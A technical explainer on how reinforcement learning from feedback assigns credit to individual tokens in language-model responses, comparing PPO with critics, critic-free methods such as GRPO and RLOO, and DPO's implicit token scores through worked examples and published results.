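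The same paper illustrates how the choice affects explanation. An agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. If credit is measured against an agent that moves at random, every step gets a similar share, though steps after the door get less. If it is measured against an agent that heads for the goal but ignores walls, picking up the key and opening the door keep their credit, but the steps after the door get almost none because that agent would have taken them anyway. Neither account is wrong, because different reference actions and different ways of continuing define different quantities, as Zhang notes. The preference labels don't determine a correct credit, so developers have to decide what they want to use it for.

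### Three cases that separate the notions

*RED* gives the example of a model asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and restates the claim, and the reward model scores the whole response 0.8. The paper objects that "Yes" receives zero reward even though it matters most. But "Yes" can still receive credit, because a critic can give it a positive advantage.

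The size of a token's advantage depends on the policy. Suppose every response beginning with "Yes" scores 0.8, every other response scores 0, and the policy writes "Yes" 95% of the time. The expected reward at the start is 0.76, so "Yes" has an advantage of only 0.04, while its counterfactual credit against the alternatives is 0.8. Every later token gets 0 on both measures because it can't affect the score. The small advantage is sensible for training, since the policy has little left to learn here, but it would be misleading as an explanation of why the response scored well.

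A token's counterfactual credit depends on which token replaces it. Changing "Yes" to "Indeed" would probably leave the rest of the answer as it was, while changing it to "No" would reverse the answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token a forking token if exchanging it for a probable alternative significantly changes the outcome. The alternative has to be probable because an absurd word could derail a response at almost any point. Keeping the rest of the text fixed is a poor way to measure the effect of a replacement. "No, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator" contradicts itself, and its score is weak evidence of what the policy would have written after "No".

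The bridge summary is a good response with one false figure, and its reward is 1.2. If the policy's average reward for this news report is 1.0, equal credit gives each of the 120 tokens +0.2, and training makes the false "40" more likely. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes the same problem in training with several rewards, where the penalty for an error is spread over the whole response and credit from the other rewards can outweigh it.

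The advantage can separate the error from the rest of the response. Suppose the clear and accurate opening raises the expected reward from 1.0 to 2.0 by the time the policy reaches the figure. The policy then writes "4" half the time, for an average reward of 2.8, and "40" the other half, for an average of 1.2. The opening gets +1.0 in total and "40" gets −0.8. The sum is still +0.2, but now the penalty falls on the false figure. This assumes the expected rewards are accurate at each point. If the reward model doesn't penalize wrong figures, no notion of credit will penalize them either.

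Suppose a response contains two faults, and either alone would be enough for rejection. A medical answer might recommend ten times the safe dose and later suggest a drug the patient is allergic to. In the two-choice example, B and D are the faults and the response is BD. Correcting only B gives AD and correcting only D gives BC. Both still earn 0, so the counterfactual credit of each fault is 0 when the rest of the response stays the same. The advantage is −1/4 for B and 0 for D, because the response earns 0 after B whatever comes next. The Shapley value is −1/8 for each.

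This even split depends on what it means to leave a token unfixed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim resample the later tokens from the policy whenever the earlier text changes, because the original tokens may no longer make sense there. Their version also gives 3/8 and 3/8 on AC, but on BD it gives −1/4 and 0, the same as the advantage.

It may not matter for training that D gets no blame in BD, because the policy will also generate AD, where D has an advantage of −1/2, and can learn from that response that D is a mistake. But a person who uses only the credits in BD to find out what was wrong with it would correct the dose and leave in the drug that the patient is allergic to.

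## How PPO and its simpler relatives spread one score over a response

For training, the advantage has a practical merit. If each token's credit equals its advantage, the average update points in the direction in which the policy's expected reward rises fastest. This direction is the policy gradient:

policy gradient = E[Σₜ A(sₜ, yₜ) × ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the text before token t, A is the token's advantage, and ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the change in the model's parameters that raises the token's probability most quickly. A token's credit therefore sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down. The true advantages are unknown, so every method must estimate them from the scores of sampled responses. PPO does this with a critic. Several simpler methods drop the critic and give every token in a response the same credit.

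### PPO step by step

Once the reward model has scored a batch of responses, the software assembles a reward for every token:

rₜ = −β × log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)), plus the reward model's score if t is the last token.

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled a token's probability, the penalty lowers that token's reward by about 0.07. In standard PPO, these deductions are the only rewards assigned to individual tokens from the start. Some newer implementations, including the PPO baseline in *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), subtract the penalty directly from the training objective instead, so every token except the last has a reward of zero. The arithmetic below ignores the penalty for simplicity, which doesn't change the argument.

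The critic is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model or the reward model, with an output layer that produces one number, V(sₜ), for each position in the text. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the response's final reward. In the bridge summary, the target is 1.2 at all 120 positions, both before and after the false figure. The critic can learn that a good opening is worth more than 1.2 only from other summaries that open similarly and score higher.

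PPO turns the critic's estimates into credit by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It starts with the change at each token,

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is 0 once the response is complete. The credit of a token is its own change plus a diminishing share of the later ones:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Developers set λ between 0 and 1. Without discounting, if λ is 1 and R is the score of the response, the sum is

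Âₜ = [V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] + [V(sₜ₊₂) − V(sₜ₊₁)] + … + [R − V(sₘ)] = R − V(sₜ).

Every estimate except the first is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel and each token gets the final reward minus the critic's estimate just before that token. If λ is 0, only the first bracket remains, so each token before the last gets the change in the estimate, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and the last token gets R − V(sₘ).

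In the two-choice example, an accurate critic estimates a value of 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after A and 0 after B. If the policy writes AC, setting λ = 0 gives A a credit of 1/4 and C a credit of 1/2, which are the exact advantages. Setting λ = 1 gives C the same credit but gives A 3/4. If the policy writes AD instead, A's credit with λ = 1 is −1/4, so with this setting A's credit is right only on average.

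This suggests that λ = 0 is better, but only if the critic is accurate. Suppose it wrongly estimates 0.1 after A and 0.3 after B. With λ = 0, A gets −0.15 and B gets +0.05, so training favours B, the worse token, however many responses it samples. With λ = 1, A still averages 1/4 and B still gets −1/4, because the critic's errors cancel. Choosing λ therefore means trading off bias, an error that remains however many responses are sampled, against variance, which is noise that averages out over more samples.

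In the bridge summary, that noise falls on the words shortly before the error. The expected reward was 2.0 just before the figure and 1.2 just after "40". With λ = 0, the "40" gets −0.8 and its neighbours get about 0. With λ = 1, both the "40" and the harmless word before it get 1.2 − 2.0 = −0.8. Using the critic this way removes the penalty from tokens after the error, which get 0, but tokens shortly before it are still penalized until summaries with the right figure offset this by giving them +0.8.

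The effect of a given λ between 0 and 1 depends on the length of the response. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹¹⁹, or about 0.002, in the credit of the first of 120 tokens, so the critic's intermediate estimates supply nearly all of that credit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by following earlier work in setting λ = 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens. In long responses, the weight of the final reward at the first token then stays near e^(−1/α), which is 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5.

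The last step is the update itself. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the response. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρ × Âₜ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Âₜ),

where clip moves any value outside the range to its nearest end. Kazemnejad and colleagues set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and has positive credit, the objective stops rewarding an increase at 0.12. If its credit is negative, the objective stops rewarding a decrease at 0.08. PPO needs such a limit because it reuses each batch for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the one that wrote the responses. The limit affects the size of the changes but does not decide which token earned the score.

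### The same credit for every token

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, can treat the whole response as one action. The update is then (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x), where b is a baseline, a number subtracted from R to reduce noise. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, this is the same update as giving every token a credit of R − b.

The methods in this family differ mainly in the baseline:

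- REINFORCE, as *Back to Basics* implements it, subtracts a moving average of the rewards seen during training.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the others.
- ReMax subtracts the reward of the response that the policy writes when it always picks the most probable token.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

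Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and only one is correct. The correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. RLOO gives every token of the correct answer a credit of 1 and every token of the others −0.14. GRPO gives 2.65 and −0.38. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, both methods give every token 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

Equal credit is right on average, for two reasons. First, the policy samples later tokens anew in each response, so the average of R over many responses that share a token and the text before it approaches Q(s, a), the expected reward after that token. This is why A's credit in the two-choice example averages (3/4 − 1/4)/2 = 1/4, its true advantage.

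The second reason is that shifting the baseline doesn't change the average update. After A, equal credit gives C 3/4 and D −1/4, while their advantages are 1/2 and −1/2, so both credits are 1/4 too high. Because the probabilities of C and D must add up to 1, the effects of this equal excess cancel out when weighted by how often each occurs. Only the difference between the two credits affects learning on average, and that difference is 1 under either method. For the same reason, a critic's errors don't change the average update when λ is 1, because the critic then serves only as a baseline.

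The baseline may be any number that does not depend on the token chosen. RLOO meets this condition because it leaves out the response's own reward. GRPO does not, as Kazemnejad and colleagues point out, because it includes that reward in the mean. This has little effect, since it shrinks every credit by the same factor, 7/8 for a group of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it gives some prompts more influence than others. When four of the eight answers are correct instead of one, GRPO's credit for a correct answer falls from 2.65 to 1, while RLOO's falls only from 1 to 0.57.

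Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved a general version of the calculation for A. If several responses in a group begin with the same tokens, GRPO's update is identical to one that scores the shared opening by the mean reward of those responses. An opening can therefore lose probability even if one response that uses it scored well, because the others scored badly. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for all tokens. Once a response diverges from the rest of its group, all its remaining tokens get the same score. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) makes the related claim that training without a critic still follows, in expectation, something like the gradient of a value function.

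### What equal credit costs

Noise puts A's credit off by 1/2 in every response, so estimating the average to within a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 responses that begin with A. An accurate critic with λ = 0 gives the average, 1/4, on the first such response.

Longer responses make the gradient estimate noisier, because every token that had no influence on the result still gets the full R − b. The contributions from these tokens cancel over many responses, but within a single batch they partly obscure the useful ones. For rewards between 0 and 1 and no baseline, Wei and colleagues give an upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimated from one response that grows in proportion to the response's length. The bound is C × H, where H is the number of tokens and C limits the average squared size of a single token's contribution.

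According to Zhang, responses in early RLHF had around 500 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a hard mathematics competition, and software agents in one set-up used about 131,000 per task. If the variance grew in proportion to its upper bound and the useful signal stayed the same, the competition answers would need 46 times as many samples as the early RLHF responses for equally precise updates. An upper bound can't show that the variance actually grows this way, but Wei and colleagues also measured GRPO's noise, relative to its signal, in two simulated control tasks. When episodes became 40 times longer, the relative noise rose 41-fold in one task and 28-fold in the other.

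Much of the noise may come from the later parts of a response. Hwang and Kim (2026, *PS-PPO*) cut a model's solutions to maths problems at various points and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. The chance of a correct answer often settled well before the end. Tokens after that point can do little to change the outcome, but they receive the same credit as the decisive ones. To save computation, Hwang and Kim's method updates the policy on only a randomly chosen opening of each response, and reweights the tokens so that the average update stays the same. Its accuracy remained comparable to that of strong critic-free methods.

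### The case against critics

By 2024, PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF, and *Back to Basics* set out to show that most of its components were unnecessary. It relied partly on the bandit argument that a response is effectively a single action. The team also expected little noise, because a fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, whereas reinforcement learning traditionally starts from a random policy. They therefore expected that using a biased critic to reduce the noise would do more harm than good.

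They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models trained on preference pairs. When they ran PPO with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, the reward rose with each increase in λ. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's outputs to reference responses.

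| Method | Credit of a token | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | GAE with a critic | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping | R − V(sₜ) | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | R − moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | R − mean of the other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows are the most informative comparison because both methods use the complete reward and differ mainly in whether a critic supplies the baseline. REINFORCE beat PPO by 0.3 to 3.0 points, so the critic had no visible benefit. RLOO's larger lead may come partly from its extra responses per prompt. PPO's result with Llama is weaker evidence than it looks because its replies averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that something beyond credit assignment went wrong in that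 run.

The experiments support dropping the critic for short responses, but the bandit argument alone does not. Deterministic transitions remove the noise that comes from the environment, but in text generation the noise in a token's credit comes from the policy's own later choices. The two-choice example has deterministic transitions, yet A's credit still jumps between 3/4 and −1/4. A good critic could remove that noise, if one can be trained.

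### How inaccurate the critics were

Kazemnejad and colleagues examined PPO's critic on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer and the value of a partial solution is its chance of success. They estimated the true chance at each step by sampling 256 continuations. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of the sampled value started low and rose to about 65% over training. They also tested whether the critic ranked the best of five possible next steps highest, and for most of training it did little better than random guessing.

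The usual diagnostic, explained variance, had not revealed the problem. It is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect critic scores 1 and one that always predicts the average scores 0. PPO's critics scored 0.7 to 0.9. But a critic can score well by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it cannot tell good steps from bad ones within the same solution, which credit assignment requires it to do. The critics' errors also grew towards the end of solutions, perhaps because the critics had partly memorised how solutions to the training problems begin.

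VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations. At each step of a solution, the current policy writes nine continuations, and their average reward estimates the value of the text so far. Every token in the step then gets the change in estimated value from the start of the step to its end. In one solution about the vertex of a parabola, two steps that complete the square received 0.2 and 0.5, and all the others received 0. The estimates are unbiased but imprecise. If the true chance of success is one half, an average of nine samples has a standard error of 0.17, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.24.

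VinePPO's estimates were accurate enough to give it a higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on two sets of maths problems, with both models tested. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it matched PPO's best accuracy on the harder set in 2.8 times fewer updates. Each update took nearly twice as long because of the extra sampling, so it reached that accuracy 1.5 times faster. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it needed 9 times fewer updates and was 3 times faster. Accuracy improved each time the number of continuations was raised, from one to three to nine.

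The team attributes the gain to better value estimates alone, reasoning that the methods shared all other settings. But the methods also differed in how much their credit relied on those estimates. PPO ran with λ = 1, which worked best for it, while VinePPO used changes in value from step to step, as with λ = 0. The two differences are linked in practice, because relying on poor estimates introduces bias.

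### Attempts to build better critics

Part of the trouble is that a critic's early predictions can be poor. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a new critic had an explained variance of −32, meaning its squared errors were 33 times those of a constant guess. Training the critic before the policy raised the explained variance to about 0.55.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the chance that one fixed model would finish a solution correctly. The errors were about the same at every size. Given eight candidate steps, an ordinary critic picked the best one 20% of the time, against 12.5% for a random choice. Shan and colleagues suspect that estimating a value can take more sequential computation than one pass through a network allows. They built a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score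 from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight steps 33% of the time, and its errors shrank as the network grew.

Estimating a value differs from judging whether a text is correct. When prompted to estimate values, even GPT-5 made much larger errors than the specially trained critic, probably because it had little information about how often the smaller model goes wrong. The reasoning critic improved the final policy modestly. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary critic, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Each round of training with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

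*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain from giving the critic more information. The critic receives the partial solution and about 30 other solutions to the same problem, each labelled with its reward. These show what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to behave. The policy never receives the other solutions, so it can still work without them after training.

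Any extra information given to the critic must not depend on the next token once the text so far is known. If the critic received the finished response and its reward, it could return that reward as its estimate. R − V(sₜ) would then be 0 for every token, and the policy would learn nothing. The team trained such a critic as a check, and it reached zero training error, but its estimates had no correlation with useful token values. Other responses to the same prompt don't cause this problem because the policy samples them independently.

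The additional solutions cut the critic's squared error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a response, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third. The team then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 of its own responses. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, was as follows:

| Training method | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary critic | 17.3% | 11.5% |
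| PPO, critic with other solutions | 16.6% | 29.3% |

The untrained model scored 9.5%, and the model trained with GRPO scored 19.0%. Relying entirely on the critic's estimates made the result worse with an ordinary critic, as in the 2024 experiments with different values of λ, but produced the best result of any method tested with the better critic. The same held on three other benchmarks. This supports the view that critics had failed because they were inaccurate rather than because credit for individual tokens is useless.

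The better critic brought no gain at λ = 0.99, and the reason is less clear. Manvi and colleagues explain that credit then comes mostly from the final reward, but in a response of 1,000 tokens, the final reward would have a weight of only 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, in the first token's credit. For most tokens, λ = 0.99 instead blends changes in the critic's estimates over roughly the next hundred tokens, which may have blurred the signal. The comparison with GRPO is also limited, because both critics had already trained on 32 of the model's earlier solutions per problem, while GRPO used only the 1,024 new responses. The critic stayed fixed during a single short round of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would stay accurate as the policy changed.

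### When a critic is worth its cost

Wei and colleagues ran more than 1,200 training runs to find out when PPO beats GRPO, and the answer depended heavily on batch size, the number of responses behind each update. They summarise an estimate of the policy gradient by two numbers. The alignment c shows how closely its average points in the true direction, with 1 for a perfect match. The noise scale ν is its variance relative to the squared size of that average. For a batch of B responses, the expected alignment of the update is roughly

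c / √(1 + ν/B).

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100 because its critic is biased but reduces noise, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 responses, the update's alignment is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. With 10,000 responses, it is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO. The two methods have equal alignment at 1,500 responses. GRPO does better above that number because a larger batch averages out its noise but doesn't reduce PPO's bias.

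Real training followed this pattern. On mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version with batches of 1,024 or more. When agents worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens, PPO led by as much as 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. These two language tasks differ in more than length, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting. The control tasks isolate length better. In the simplest one, the batch size at which GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic rose from 4 for episodes of 5 steps to 256 for 25 steps and 65,536 for 200 steps.

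The computation required follows the same division. In the terminal task, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 while using about a quarter of the computation, an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. The critics in these language tasks were trained beforehand and had access to reference answers or hidden tests, so a critic without these advantages might do worse.

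These results favour equal credit for conventional RLHF, where responses are fairly short and a reward model can score large batches with little computation. A critic is better suited to an agent that needs an hour of computation for each attempt. The evidence for better critics also comes entirely from tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics, where one wrong step can decide the whole reward. A preference score may depend a little on tone, order and detail throughout a response, which would leave a critic fewer sharp changes to detect. The bridge summary is closer to the mathematics problems than a reply that readers find cold, because its fault is a single false figure.

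## How DPO assigns credit, and whether its token scores can be trusted

PPO and its critic-free relatives use many responses sampled during training to estimate which tokens matter. DPO does no sampling and has no critic, so no part of it estimates the value of a partial response. A DPO-trained model still provides a score for every token, which is β times the log of the ratio between the token's probability under that model and its probability under the reference model. These scores add up to the response's implicit reward. Some researchers interpret them as credit, and some methods use them as token-level rewards in PPO.

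### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

DPO has the same objective as PPO, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. If we could set the probability of every response freely, the best policy for a prompt x would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the objective for any policy π equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities but tilts them towards high rewards. If one response has a reward β higher than another, its relative probability grows by a factor of about 2.7.

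Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is hopeless. DPO avoids this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. With the trainable policy π in place of π*, the loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is

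loss = −log σ(m), where m = β log(π(w | x) / π_ref(w | x)) − β log(π(l | x) / π_ref(l | x)).

The margin m is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Fitting it to the labels trains the policy directly.

### One weight for the whole pair

The direction that lowers this loss fastest is

β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(w | x) − ∇ log π(l | x)].

The factor σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong preference under the current implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.12 when m reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 if m drops to −2.

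The log probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so DPO gives every token of the preferred response the weight βσ(−m) and every token of the rejected response the weight −βσ(−m). If β is 0.1, each of the 120 tokens in the rejected bridge summary starts with a weight of −0.05, whether it belongs to the false figure or to a correct sentence. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* that this treats all tokens as equally important to the quality of the text.

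Shared openings are an exception. If both summaries began with "The repair cost", the terms for these words would have opposite signs and cancel exactly, so the update would begin at the first difference, "4" against "40". The terms for later words would cancel only partly, even if the words were the same, because the model would be predicting "million" after "4" in one summary and after "40" in the other. A pair that differed only in the figure would therefore direct most of the update at the figure. But labellers usually compare responses that the model wrote independently, and these may differ from the first word.

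### The policy as a Q-function

Equal weights in each update need not produce equal scores by the end of training. Over thousands of pairs, a kind of mistake that occurs mainly in rejected responses loses probability, while phrases that occur equally often on both sides are pushed up about as often as down. Rafailov and colleagues worked out in 2024 what the token scores would be if training reached the optimum. Let V*(s) be the highest expected reward, net of the KL penalty, that a policy can still obtain from the text s. Then

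β log(π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where s′ is the text after token a. The left side is the token's DPO score. The right side is the token's reward plus the change in value, which is potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. It is also the token's advantage under the optimal policy. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore contain the information that PPO's critic is meant to supply.

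The result also gives a meaning to the logits, the raw numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Multiplied by β, the logits are optimal Q-values for some reward, apart from a constant that may vary by position. This is true of every language model, including one that nobody has trained on preferences, so it doesn't show that the reward is the one people have in mind. Whether it is depends on the training pairs.

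Rafailov and colleagues proved that token scores restricted to this form can still represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, because shaping leaves preferences between complete responses unchanged.

In the two-choice example, AC earns a reward of 1 and the other three responses earn 0. Suppose that β is 1 and the reference model chooses evenly each time. The value after A is log(½ × e¹ + ½ × e⁰), or 0.62, and the value after B is 0. The value at the start is log(½ × e^0.62 + ½ × e⁰), or 0.36. The scores follow from these values:

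| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | DPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| B | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| C after A | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D after A | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.62 |

The scores of A and C add up to 0.64, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.36. The optimal policy chooses A 65% of the time and follows it with C 73% of the time, so it writes AC in 48% of its responses, compared with 25% for the reference model.

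The scores depend on β as well as on the reward. As β grows, A's score approaches 1/4 and C's approaches 1/2, their ordinary advantages under the reference model. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy generates AC almost every time, and both scores are about 0.07. They can't go much higher, because no probability can exceed 1 and a token's score therefore can't exceed β × log(1/π_ref). For a token that the reference model already generates 95% of the time, such as the "Yes" in the Mickey Mouse answer, the limit is 0.05β. A score near zero may therefore mean that the token doesn't matter, or only that the reference model already gave it a high probability.

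### What the preference pairs leave open

All of this describes the optimum, and the training pairs may not be enough to identify it. Suppose that labellers compare only AC with BD, and prefer AC 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward difference of 1. The loss is as low as it can be whenever the two total scores differ by 1. Very different policies meet this condition:

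| Policy | A | C after A | B | D after B | Share of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.26 | 0.38 | −0.36 | 0 | 48% |
| Changes only the first choice | 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 | 0 | 37% |
| Changes only the second choice | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.62 | 37% |

Which solution DPO finds depends on the network and the training procedure. If the policy is a table with a separate probability for each choice, small gradient steps from the reference model give A a score of about 0.28 and C about 0.14, whereas at the optimum C scores higher than A. The first choice moves faster because A and B are alternatives at the same point, so raising A's probability also lowers B's. C follows A and D follows B, so raising C and lowering D are separate changes.

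A comparison of AC with AD is more informative about the second choice. Both responses start with A, so A's score cancels, and a 73% preference for AC gives C a score of 0.38 and D a score of −0.62, which are their optimal values. A's score stays at 0, and DPO needs pairs with different first tokens to learn it. If accurate comparisons link all four responses, they fix every difference between the totals. The probabilities must also add up to 1, so only one policy fits, and DPO recovers all the optimal token scores.

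This is how DPO can work out how to divide a reward among tokens, which the labels alone don't specify. But it can do so only if the training pairs have good coverage, meaning they include the kinds of response that a good policy would write. Coverage also affects how many pairs DPO needs. Real datasets often contain just two responses to a prompt. The network has to infer the scores of other responses from similar prompts and responses, so the accuracy of its token scores has to be tested empirically.

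### Planted errors and sorted numbers

The best-known evidence in DPO's favour comes from the same 2024 paper. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. One post came from a job applicant who had asked for 38k to 45k and been offered 38k. The team put two errors into a correct summary of it by changing the offer to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. Both errors stood out in the token scores, while the scores of the other tokens changed little. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, and the team took this as a promising sign that DPO can combine lessons from different responses.

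They presented this as a qualitative demonstration and called for larger studies. The demonstration also lacked a control, such as a summary with correct but unusual wording, which would have helped to show whether the scores respond to errors or to surprising words.

Another experiment in the paper tested the scores indirectly. If they are optimal advantages, searching for probable text under the DPO model also means searching for high reward, net of the KL penalty. The experiment used beam search, which extends several promising partial texts at once, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. The win rate improved by 10 to 15% with five beams, but adding more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The scores evidently carry information about quality, but selecting for them too strongly favors text that they overrate.

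Jiang and colleagues saw much less credit assignment in their own example, which asked a model to arrange the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and name the first. DPO gave nearly the same score to most tokens. It scored several wrong ones lower, including a "13", but missed subtler differences between the correct and the incorrect answer. The researchers chose which cases to display, so this example and the job offer show that DPO can locate an error or miss one, but not how often it does either.

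The scores also shift during training. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) tracked which tokens had the largest scores, positive or negative, in an ordinary DPO run. Only 56% of the tokens in this group early in the run were still in it late in the run. Their own method turns the scores into token weights, and in a separate run the 20% of tokens with the largest weights early on had a 33.6% overlap with the top 20% at the end, compared with 20% expected by chance. They cite earlier work in which DPO's scores overweighted punctuation and line breaks, and suggest that such noise is typical of early training. The scores become more stable later, but that doesn't make them correct.

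Part of the noise comes from positions where many continuations are plausible. The reference model spreads its probability over many tokens there, and small changes in the policy can change the ratio a lot. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each score varied over the second half of training, and this variation had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the reference model's uncertainty. A large score is weaker evidence of credit where the reference model was uncertain than where it was confident.

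### Implicit and explicit reward models

A response's total score is easier to test than its individual token scores. If the total ranks the response wrongly, at least some of the token scores must be wrong, but a correct total doesn't prove that they are all right. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit and explicit reward models in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss, so the two differed only in how they computed the reward.

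The table shows how often each kind gave the preferred response the higher reward, averaged over the six models. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases, and translations into French and Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
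| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the meaning stayed familiar but the wording changed. In new domains they did as well or better, but their only clear lead was in one row of the results, and both kinds were close to guessing in the last row.

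A smaller experiment isolated the effect of wording. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, far worse than guessing, because they nearly always preferred disagreement when the wording changed.

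This happens because an update affects text outside the training pair differently in the two kinds of model. In an explicit reward model, a response gains reward if its internal representation resembles that of the preferred response, and such representations tend to capture meaning. In an implicit one, the particular tokens matter too. The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising the probability of "Yes" can lower that of "Sure", although the two mean the same. Razin and colleagues proved an extreme version of this. When responses are one token long and representations stay fixed during training, an implicit reward model never does better than guessing on tokens it has not seen, while an explicit one can succeed if the representations are well organised. They found the same pattern in experiments that trained the whole network.

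A low score for "40" might therefore reflect only how often that token appears in rejected summaries. If the number had been written as "forty", it might not have received a low score.

The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same network must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used a task where producing a correct answer is much harder than checking one: finding a Hamiltonian cycle (a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start). On new graphs, the implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the explicit model. The implicit model produced no correct routes when asked to generate them.

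A theorem in the paper explains how this is possible. A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by at most exp(δ/β). For δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still need about 45 million attempts to produce one. A DPO model can therefore score a response accurately and still be practically unable to generate it.

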